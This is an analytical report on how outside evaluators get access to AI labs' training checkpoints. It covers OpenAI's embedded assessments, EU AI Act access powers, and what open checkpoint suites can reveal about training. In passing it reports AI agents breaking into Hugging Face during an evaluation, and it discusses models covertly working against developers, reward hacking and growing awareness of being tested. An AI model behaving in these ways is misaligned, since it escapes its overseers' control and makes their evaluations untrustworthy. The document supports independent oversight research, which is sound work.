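Outside evaluators had seen unreleased checkpoints well before 2026. In a survey response printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that third-party assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. It named the US and UK AI safety institutes and three private groups, including Apollo and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The assessments were meant to check OpenAI's own work. The company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety.

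Evaluators wanted earlier and broader access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint come too late, because some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model, and that outsiders given only the model can't examine those procedures. The summer's incidents strengthened this case. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught this.

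*OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators desks, badges and laptops at OpenAI and the right to publish what they found. He also spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI announced a plan for outsiders to assess models during training instead of only before launch. It was in talks with the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, but it named no partner and set no terms. Evaluators might work in its offices for the most sensitive projects. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors the same day, including time for a developer to fix problems before publication.

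Anthropic had promised employee-level access first. It chose evaluators from Accenture, a consulting company to which Anthropic will pay at least $1 billion over five years. Constantin notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that in January it bought Faculty, the London firm leading the evaluation work. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from a common fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. An evaluator with so much business at stake has a reason to avoid offending its client, whatever access it gets.

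### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can see some of the resources its own researchers use, including "model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data". Each assessor's access depends on the agreed task.

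| Assessor | Task | Checkpoints and models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would show it; six people for four months | Selected training checkpoints and unreleased models, with relevant training data | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A sample of relevant checkpoints from that run | Terms not announced in detail |
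| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs with interpretability tools | Internal models | Findings as the work proceeds, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience |

OpenAI mostly controls what the assessors can examine, since it selects Apollo's checkpoints and the run that METR studies. METR has more freedom within that run. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, it can set its own priorities and revise its experiments as it learns more, subject to the agreed access and resources. Sampling checkpoints from a whole run is much more useful for finding when a behaviour first appeared than receiving two or three that the company picked.

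Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most complete account of the terms. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff members who take part. Transluce may ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

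Transluce also has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI reads it first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The committee will receive the full version. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a greater restriction for anyone interested in training, because it would presumably cover intermediate checkpoints of models that are never released.

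Apollo's terms are similar in some ways. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. A reader might then see a statement that training did not reward some behaviour, but not the rewards or the graph behind it. Apollo can explain how the redaction affects its conclusions, which helps readers judge how much to trust them but does not let anyone check them. Apollo also can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

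### Objections and the fear of leaks

Many safety researchers thought these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders see what they have missed. The same applies to checkpoints, since an assessor might never sample the steps where a run behaved strangely unless an engineer mentioned them.

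OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticizes OpenAI for having the final say over much of the investigation and for giving the assessors very different amounts of time and access. It contrasts the agreement with METR's October recommendation that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and a colleague from another non-profit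 had only six days on site, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered worse than a human researcher's.

thezvi considers the four projects worthwhile but points out that none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration, and who say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why these conversations were necessary after Altman's promise. The three are well informed about OpenAI but have an obvious grievance against it. The dismissals themselves might make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors, even with permission.

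The terms suggest that OpenAI is worried about security and about competitors learning what it knows. Apollo's announcement, as Mother Jones quotes it, lets the company withhold information for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has sections on a secure on-site environment and on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". Such waiting periods usually keep people from taking what they have learned straight to a competitor. An organization that assesses several developers could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, just by asking better questions at the second company.

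This fear is reasonable, but OpenAI has agreed to show a few outsiders some of its source code, training data and checkpoints under contract. It still controls who sees a file, where they see it and what they say afterwards. Misuse and hosting costs are not much of an obstacle when a few approved people work on the company's own machines, so the remaining restrictions more likely exist to protect intellectual property and limit embarrassment.

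### What EU regulators can demand

The voluntary agreements depend on OpenAI's consent, but a European Union regulator can require access. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and assess their risks, as Constantin notes. Other articles give the European Commission, through its AI Office, the power to check compliance. Its enforcement powers over these developers began in August 2026.

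Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that a developer must keep and other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation covers the model's architecture and parameter count, the training process, the origin and characteristics of the data, and the compute used. This would give a regulator many of the details OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report.

Article 92 goes further by letting the Commission evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike an assessor under one of the November agreements, the Commission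 does not need the developer's approval for the experts it appoints.

It is unclear whether this power covers intermediate checkpoints, because the Act refers to access to the model and does not mention them. A regulator could argue that it needs earlier versions to find out how a risk arose. A developer could reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The developer's argument would be weaker for a checkpoint of a model now on sale than for one from an internal experiment. The Act also does not expressly require developers to keep their checkpoints, so a company that deleted most of them during training, as IFM did, could provide only the rest.

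Officials would also have to protect trade secrets and source code, so even a successful request would give researchers at most a published conclusion. This would be much like Apollo's reports, except that the developer would not have chosen the investigator.

### Replication, new questions and comparison

Reported results are almost useless for replication. A researcher can check Raschka's arithmetic or thezvi's reading of the graph, but not OpenAI's measurements. Evaluator access is better because an assessor can rerun the developer's test on the same checkpoint and change the details to see whether the result holds. Apollo, for example, could use differently worded tests to repeat the measurement that rose from 2% to 20.6%. But if another laboratory doubted Apollo's result, it would need its own agreement with OpenAI, and by then the checkpoints might be gone. Pythia's checkpoints are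 public, so anyone who doubts a finding about them can download the same files.

Reported figures can answer a new question only if they happen to contain the right information. OpenAI's perplexity graph helps outsiders examine whether progress has sped up, but it doesn't show when during pretraining a model learned to do arithmetic. Assessors, METR most of all, can pursue questions that arise during their work, but only within a scope agreed with the developer. None of the four assessments is designed to study pretraining. Goodfire's task is broad enough to include it, although the task's main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models.

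That choice makes sense for safety, since some of the worrying behaviour has appeared in reinforcement learning, but it leaves most basic research on training dynamics without access. A linguist interested in how models acquire grammar, for example, would have a hard time persuading a company to grant it.

Comparing developers is the one use for which evaluator access could be better than publication by a few volunteers. The companies that publish checkpoints are not the ones with the strongest models, and each closed developer's loss figures depend on its own tokenizer and test text. An assessor with access to several companies' models could run every base model on the same private text and report the loss per character. Developers would not have to show their models to competitors and could not train on the text beforehand. The assessor could also measure the models' awareness of being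 tested at the start, middle and end of each company's reinforcement learning.

Nobody has yet announced such a comparison. Hindustan Times reports that no other laboratory's log-perplexity figures are available, and thezvi has called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. He would accept first figures that can't be compared between companies, because he thinks the change from one model to the next within a family matters most. Such figures would probably be enough to track the speed of progress at each company, but not to set the shared limits that Pachocki proposes, because other companies can't apply a limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's private code without access to that code.

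## Which questions about training only the developers can answer

The November agreements let a few assessors study some of OpenAI's checkpoints, but researchers can answer many questions about training without a developer's permission. They have answered some with Pythia and Olmo, and could answer others by training their own models. A closed developer's secrecy matters for the remaining questions, and in some cases the developer doesn't know the answer either.

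### Four kinds of question

Anyone can test Olmo 3's public checkpoints to find out when the model learned to add two numbers. Outsiders can answer a question like this if a published series of checkpoints contains the change and the checkpoints are close enough together to date it. To study the effect of particular text, they also need the order of the training data. In practice, a researcher should be able to list the files to download to answer such a question.

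Outside researchers can answer a question about training if they could plan the whole experiment from public data, published methods and a budget. For example, the public checkpoints don't show whether a model trained without school textbooks would take longer to learn addition, but anyone with enough compute could find out by training two models on public text and leaving the textbooks out of one. Such experiments can answer questions about language models in general, but not about one particular model, because a rerun produces different weights.

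Some questions about a model's training can be answered only from the developer's files, because a new run by someone else would not settle them. For example, only OpenAI's records can show when GPT-6.2 Astra learned to add. If the developer has deleted the files, nobody can answer these questions any more.

Even a developer can't answer a question about training from its existing records if the answer depends on a run that never took place. For example, OpenAI might want to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have learned to add at the same step if its training text had been shuffled differently. Having every checkpoint, every log and the full data order would not be enough. OpenAI would have to train the model again and change only the shuffle.

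All four questions are about addition, so a question's class depends on its wording as well as its subject. The class can also change. When IFM published K2 Horizon's checkpoints, anyone who could afford to run them could answer some questions about large models that had previously required a developer's records.

### In what order skills appear

To find out when models learn particular skills, researchers need early checkpoints from several models and a separate test for each skill. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied ten models from the Pythia, Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and LLM360 families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 checkpoints from each model, all from the first trillion tokens of training.

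They wrote 91 tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a word, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 chained simple tasks together, for example by asking for "running" in capital letters. Liu and colleagues dated each skill to the first checkpoint at which the model's accuracy exceeded 80%, then ranked the skills by date. They compared the rankings of two models with Spearman's correlation, which for lists without ties is

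ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of skills and *d* is the difference between a skill's rank in one model and its rank in the other. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. If two models learned four skills in the same order except for one pair of neighbours, the sum of the squared differences would be 2 and the correlation would be 0.8.

Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple cases of working out whom a pronoun refers to came early in every model. Changing letters to capitals came next, followed by changing the form of a word, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally the harder combinations. A combined task appeared no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one of its parts in 19, and before both in three. All three involved picking out the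 first letter of a word, so the cause may be how the test posed that task.

Liu and colleagues call this regularity an implicit curriculum, but it depends on how they defined when a model learned a skill. When they used the first checkpoint at which a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, the agreement between models fell substantially. They suggest this is because a weak model can reach a fraction of a poor best score before it can do the task. That is plausible, but the fixed threshold has a weakness too. Skills that a model never mastered are tied for last place, which raises the correlation between models that fail the same hard tasks. The correlation therefore partly measures which tasks are hard, not only when models learn them.

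Agreement was also weaker between models of very different sizes. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 2 had a correlation of 0.93, but the 1- and 13-billion versions had a correlation of only 0.72. The 1-billion version correlated more strongly with a Pythia model of similar size (0.92), although the two were trained on different text. Nobody knows whether the order would keep changing between 13 billion parameters and the size of a commercial model.

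A second result might help outsiders who have few checkpoints. Liu and colleagues extracted a "function vector" for each task, a summary of the model's internal activity while it does the task correctly. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves. The team predicted the curves of 26 held-out combined tasks from the vectors and the curves of the other tasks. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. If the method works with vectors taken from the final weights alone, an open-weight developer could publish a few kilobytes of learning curves and let outsiders estimate many others.

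Larger models probably learn these simple tasks very early, so the more interesting skills at frontier scale are ones that none of the ten models has. Some researchers have moved on to harder tests. Ai2's *Watching an LLM learn math skills* (2025) describes how a Stanford team turned the American school mathematics curriculum into thousands of questions and tested Olmo on them. K2 Horizon's checkpoints are good for studying tool use. They are less useful for ranking simple skills, because probably only about five of the flagship model's checkpoints come from the first trillion tokens.

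### Why intermediate checkpoints look worse than complete runs

Studies of this kind assume that a checkpoint accurately reflects what the model had learned by that point. Qi and colleagues tested a related assumption, that a checkpoint at 20 billion tokens is as good as a model trained for 20 billion tokens in total. They trained models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts in a 160-billion-token run. Before the mathematics tests, they fine-tuned each model on 100,000 examples.

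| Model | Average on multiple-choice tests | Easiest mathematics problems, solved in at least one of 16 attempts | Next-easiest problems, same measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete run, 20 billion tokens | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Checkpoint at 20 billion | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| Complete run, 40 billion tokens | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| Checkpoint at 40 billion | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

The checkpoints did worse on every measure, mainly because their learning rate was still high. Qi and colleagues advise against using them as substitutes for fully trained smaller models. The checkpoints are still useful for studying how the 160-billion-token run was going when they were saved.

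The gaps vary widely by skill. Multiple-choice scores were only 0.3 or 0.4 points lower, while success on the easiest mathematics problems fell by about half in the 40-billion-token comparison. If a high learning rate masks some skills more than others, raw checkpoints will make those skills seem to emerge later than they did. Researchers could correct for this by annealing a copy of each checkpoint before testing it. If each copy needed 4% of the original run's compute, annealing 20 checkpoints would take 80% as much compute as that run, so researchers would need a lot of compute as well as public checkpoints.

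### When internal features form

Here researchers need access to the model's internal activity at many points in training. They can't get this from published scores or from a service that only returns text. To track how a feature formed, Xu and colleagues chose the 25 pieces of text that activated it most strongly in the finished model, then went back to see how the earlier checkpoints had handled the same text. Their measure of progress at step *t* is

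*M*(*t*) = (average similarity within the feature's 25 examples) − (average similarity within a random set)

where similarity compares the directions of the model's internal activity for two pieces of text. If the 25 examples have an average similarity of 0.7 and random ones have 0.4, the feature's progress is 0.3. For most concept features this number started low, rose smoothly and levelled off. Sudden jumps were the exception.

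After a feature formed, the direction that represents it in the model's internal activity kept changing until late in training. A tool built to monitor a concept at one checkpoint might therefore fail on a later one, even though the model still has the concept.

The finding that single-word features exist from the start is less surprising than it sounds, since even an untrained network probably responds similarly to each occurrence of the same word. The method starts from the finished model, so the progress measure would miss a feature that formed halfway through training and later disappeared. The main results come from one layer of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, with checks on other layers and models.

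Later research has used newer models. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) mainly used 37 checkpoints from the first 76 billion tokens of training for a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2, one for every 1,000 steps, along with 20 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Its main experiments took about six hours on Apple hardware. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tracks individual neurons through 56 checkpoints of three model families that, like Inkling, use only some of their parameters at a time. Of these, 43 come from Ai2's OLMoE and only 13 from the other two families.

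For some questions, the spacing of the checkpoints matters more than the size of the model. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested whether recent changes in a model's weights predict the next ones. For each measurement, they compared the changes between several neighbouring checkpoints with the change over the next five checkpoints. Small sets of parameters, such as biases, moved more predictably than the large weight matrices, where only small and shifting groups of weights were predictable. Their language models were Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. K2 Horizon's flagship is hundreds of times larger, but it would be a poor choice for this experiment because its public checkpoints are thousands of steps apart.

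Frontier models may contain many more features than small models, including some for concepts that small models never form. A researcher could now look for these in K2 Horizon, at considerable expense. To look for them in a commercial model, a researcher would need the developer's checkpoints.

### What a model memorizes, and when

Explaining why a model retains some facts and not others requires the data order as well as checkpoints. Ai2 describes a "learnability threshold", meaning that a fact has to appear several times in training before a model retains it. Popular facts cross this threshold more easily because they occur more often.

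Some of the best public evidence still comes from Pythia, which found a link between how often terms occurred in the training text and how accurately its models answered questions about them. This link concerns facts, and a model can state a fact without being able to repeat any sentence that contains it. The Google DeepMind study of membership inference addresses the memorization of particular texts, but its models had at most 1 billion parameters.

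With Pythia's data order, a researcher could measure how long one reading of a passage lasts. The researcher would choose passages that the model read between two checkpoints, along with similar passages that it read only much later, and compare the change in loss:

effect of reading = (fall in loss on the passages read) − (fall in loss on the passages not yet read)

Suppose the loss on both groups of passages is 3.0 at the first checkpoint. At the second, it is 2.6 for the passages the model has trained on and 2.9 for the others. Because the model improves at predicting all text during training, including text it hasn't trained on, only the 0.3 difference between the groups is due to training on those passages. If the losses 20,000 steps later are 2.7 and 2.8, forgetting has reduced that effect by two-thirds, to 0.1.

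Scale could change these results in either direction. The effect of term frequency appeared only in Pythia's larger models, which suggests that bigger models may retain more from the same number of exposures. Commercial developers also choose and repeat their annealing data more deliberately than EleutherAI did. K2 Horizon would be a good test, but outsiders can recover only part of its data order.

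The developer of a commercial model could tell when the model was trained on a certain document if it had kept the data order. It is harder to tell whether the model would have learned a fact without that document, because that requires a second run without it. If the document came late in training, the developer could go back to a checkpoint from shortly before and repeat only the end of training, as EleutherAI did when it changed the pronouns in Pythia's data. For a document from the first week of a frontier run, the comparison would cost nearly as much as the run itself.

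### How much runs differ by chance

A developer that trains a model once gets one result from a range of possible ones. To estimate how wide the range is, statisticians use the variance

*s*² = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1)

where *x* is the score of each run, *x̄* is the average and *n* is the number of runs. With a single run, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero, so one run gives no estimate at all. This affects ordinary comparisons. Suppose chance alone gives a model's score a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two equally good models would then have a standard deviation of 1.4, and they would differ by 2 points or more about one time in six.

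van der Wal and colleagues have the best public evidence, from ten runs at each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters. Both the starting weights and the batches varied, so the results can't show which mattered more. Average scores were very similar across runs of the same size, but the models often disagreed about individual questions. The study measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was about 0.5 for most of training. For questions with four equally common answers, that means that two models gave the same answer about 62% of the time.

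A developer can predict a model's average score better than any particular answer. For example, OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss, which is an average over a great deal of text. Chance may be a large part of why a commercial model holds one odd belief, but outsiders have no second model to compare it with.

The two runs that went badly wrong both had 410 million parameters. If all 50 runs had been equally likely to fail, both failures would have been among the ten largest models only about 4% of the time. This hints that larger models are less stable, though two failures are very few. van der Wal and colleagues also used statistics of the weights to sort every checkpoint into one of five states. Stable runs went through the states in order, while the two failed runs went back to an earlier state and left the normal path well before their scores dropped. The method was disappointing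 as an early warning, because it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict the final result reliably.

At 7 billion parameters, anyone with enough compute can repeat the experiment. Another team has trained ten Llama-style models of that size on 210 billion tokens each, but van der Wal and colleagues note that its checkpoints are not public. The cost makes this impractical at frontier scale. Ten runs at Epoch AI's estimated cost for Grok 4 would total $4.9 billion, about as much as OpenAI spent on all its research and development computing in 2024. A developer can repeat the last part of a run more cheaply, as Ai2 did when it annealed Olmo 3 twice, but this measures only the differences that arise after the two copies separate.

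### When unwanted behaviour arises in reinforcement learning

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. Evaluation awareness means recognizing that a situation is a test. To find out when a model starts doing either, researchers need the tasks and graders, checkpoints from throughout the reinforcement learning run, and preferably a sample of what the model wrote at each stage.

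The clearest published figure, the rise from 2% to 20.6% in awareness of being tested, comes from an experimental OpenAI run whose checkpoints outsiders can't examine. Public series of post-training checkpoints are short. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses all the released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 Instruct, six intermediate ones and the final model.

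Qi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their own 1-billion-parameter model, using up to 400,000 examples and rewarding correct answers. The gains levelled off at around 150,000 to 200,000 examples. With 350,000 or more, performance dropped sharply because, in the last steps, the model had learned to write answers that often exceeded its length limit. This didn't happen when the team instead repeated 100,000 examples many times. The failure is probably not reward hacking, since an unfinished answer earns nothing, but it shows that unwanted behaviour can appear late and suddenly in a run that had been going well.

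Another of their findings explains why small models may not reveal whether larger ones will learn reward hacking. Reinforcement learning mostly made their models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce occasionally, and did little to expand the range of problems they could solve. If the same holds for bad behaviour, a model has to find a trick by chance before training can reinforce it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a small model finds a certain flaw in the grader once in a million attempts, and the run includes 100,000 attempts. The model has only about a 10% chance of ever receiving the reward. A more capable model that finds the flaw once in a thousand attempts will receive it about 100 times, and each reward makes the trick more common. The same tasks and grader could therefore produce reward hacking in a large model and none in a small one.

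Qi and colleagues studied models of up to 4 billion parameters and say their work leaves training for safety and tool use unexplored. Reward hacking and evaluation awareness matter most in those areas, so METR's sample of checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is better suited to this question than any public series. The sample still can't show whether the behaviour was bound to appear. OpenAI could find out by restarting the run from the same model, which would at least avoid repeating the pretraining.

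### A replacement for Pythia

Much of this evidence comes from Pythia, which is more than three years old. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released a suite of newer small models to replace it. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Ai2 also published the training data, code and evaluation results.

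In *Olmicro*, a Korean summary of the technical report, Park (2026) lists four ways in which Pythia has aged. Its largest model scores no better than chance on MMLU and below 5% on GSM8K, so researchers can't use it to study how a model acquires the skills in those tests. Pythia models can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, have a standard design that some newer models have moved away from, and went through pretraining but none of the later stages. Every Olmicro model goes through pretraining, an annealing-like stage on selected text and an extension to long documents, and can read about 64,000 tokens.

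Newer small models were already available, but most come without checkpoints, as Ai2 points out. Google's small Gemma 3 and Meta's small Llama 3.2 models also learned partly from larger "teacher" models, so a difference between, say, a 1-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion one might come from the teacher and not from their size. Olmo 3, Marin and Apertus have no models below 7 billion parameters, which makes pretraining experiments expensive.

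Olmicro's training stages are easy to separate because the learning rate falls to zero at the end of each one, and the next starts from the resulting weights with a fresh optimizer state. A researcher can therefore take any pretraining checkpoint and try a different second stage. Ai2 also published the optimizer states for anyone who wants to continue pretraining.

The small sizes also make repeated runs affordable. Park reports an estimated training time of one day for the smallest model and 103 days for the largest, on a single machine with eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs. At an assumed $5 per GPU-hour, ten runs would cost about $10,000 for the smallest model and $1 million for the largest. Universities could study how training runs differ by chance in models up to seven times larger than those of van der Wal and colleagues, although the larger sizes would require a substantial grant.

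Olmicro is less useful for questions about post-training. Ai2 reports that reinforcement learning made the models much better at mathematics, but according to Park, the release includes neither the post-trained models nor the code for that stage. Researchers would have to do the post-training themselves.

### Whether small open suites are enough

People who think small suites are enough can point to similarities in how models develop. Models learn simple skills in much the same order across sizes and datasets. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how much linguistic information they could read from the internal activity of models of different sizes, and the curves had a correlation of 0.99. They also cite research in which several internal mechanisms appeared in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens, whatever the model's size. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the four smaller Olmicro models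 and predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. If models of different sizes develop in the same way, a small one is better to study, because researchers can realistically test it at every checkpoint, alter its data and train it ten times.

The argument against this is that the regularity covers a narrow range of compute. Olmicro's largest model took about 3.6 times as much compute as its second largest. Grok 4 took roughly 6,000 times as much as Olmicro's largest, and the developers of commercial models add long stages of reinforcement learning. An average score can also follow a smooth trend while individual abilities don't. Several findings have failed to carry over from one model to another, even when all the models were small by commercial standards.

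| Finding | In the smaller models or runs | In the larger ones |
|---|---|---|
| Order of simple skills | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Correlation of 0.79 with the 12-billion Pythia, 0.64 with the 13-billion Olmo 2 |
| Average benchmark score | Four Olmicro models, up to 1.4 billion | Predicted to within 0.3 points at 2.7 billion |
| Signs of a failing run | Weight statistics from models of 31 to 160 million | Identified both failures at 410 million; statistics from the 14-million model did not |
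| Fall in accuracy during training | Present in Pythia models up to 160 million | Absent at 410 million |
| Benefit of a larger model | After 80 billion tokens, 1 billion parameters did slightly better than 4 billion | After 160 billion tokens, 4 billion did far better |
| Harm from long pretraining | Present in OLMo-1B | Absent in a 7-billion OLMo on as much text |
| Best data mixture | Heavy in instructions at 1.5 billion | IFM predicted that this mixture would do worst at 31 billion |

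The comparison between 1 and 4 billion parameters comes from Qi and colleagues. After fine-tuning, each model's answer to a mathematics problem was the majority vote of 16 attempts. With 80 billion tokens of pretraining, the smaller model scored 14.1% and the larger 13.2%, so a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the extra parameters did not help. With 160 billion tokens, the scores were 14.2% and 26.4%.

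Performance on tests of social reasoning also depends on scale. In a false-belief test, a model reads about a character who has not seen an object being moved and has to predict where the character will look for it. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tracked this ability across checkpoints of Olmo 2 and of Pythia models of similar size. Improvement depended on both model size and the amount of training text, and Pythia had trained on about a tenth as much text as Olmo 2. Someone who studied only small Pythia models could easily have missed how the ability develops.

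Suites of small models have been most reliable for simple skills and for events early in pretraining that all the models go through. They have been less reliable for choices that involve tradeoffs, such as the data mixture or the length of training, because the balance can shift with scale. They also can't show how an ability develops if no small model acquires it. K2 Horizon partly addresses this last limitation, but it is one family with unusual data, and its developers trained the flagship only once.

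### The five questions by class

Each question has versions that belong in different classes.

| Question | Public checkpoints can answer | Anyone with enough compute can answer | Only a frontier developer's records can answer | Unanswered even inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In what order do skills appear? | The order of simple skills in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Whether different data or full annealing changes the order | When a commercial model acquired its advanced skills | Whether a second run of that model would have followed the same order |
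| When do internal features form? | How features form in small models and, at greater expense, in K2 Horizon | Whether a change in model design delays them | When a commercial model formed a particular concept | Whether the concept would have formed at the same time under a different data order |
| What does a model memorize, and when? | How long the effect of one reading lasts in Pythia | How many repetitions a text needs, with copies planted in the data | When a commercial model memorized a particular text | What it would have known if an early document had been missing |
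| How much do runs differ by chance? | The spread across ten runs, up to 410 million parameters | The spread at a few billion parameters | The effect of repeating the last part of a run, if the developer has tried it | The spread across complete frontier runs |
| When does unwanted behaviour arise in reinforcement learning? | Changes across the few public post-training series | When small models begin to exploit a flawed grader | When reward hacking or evaluation awareness began in a commercial run | Whether the behaviour was likely or a matter of chance, unless the developer repeats the run |
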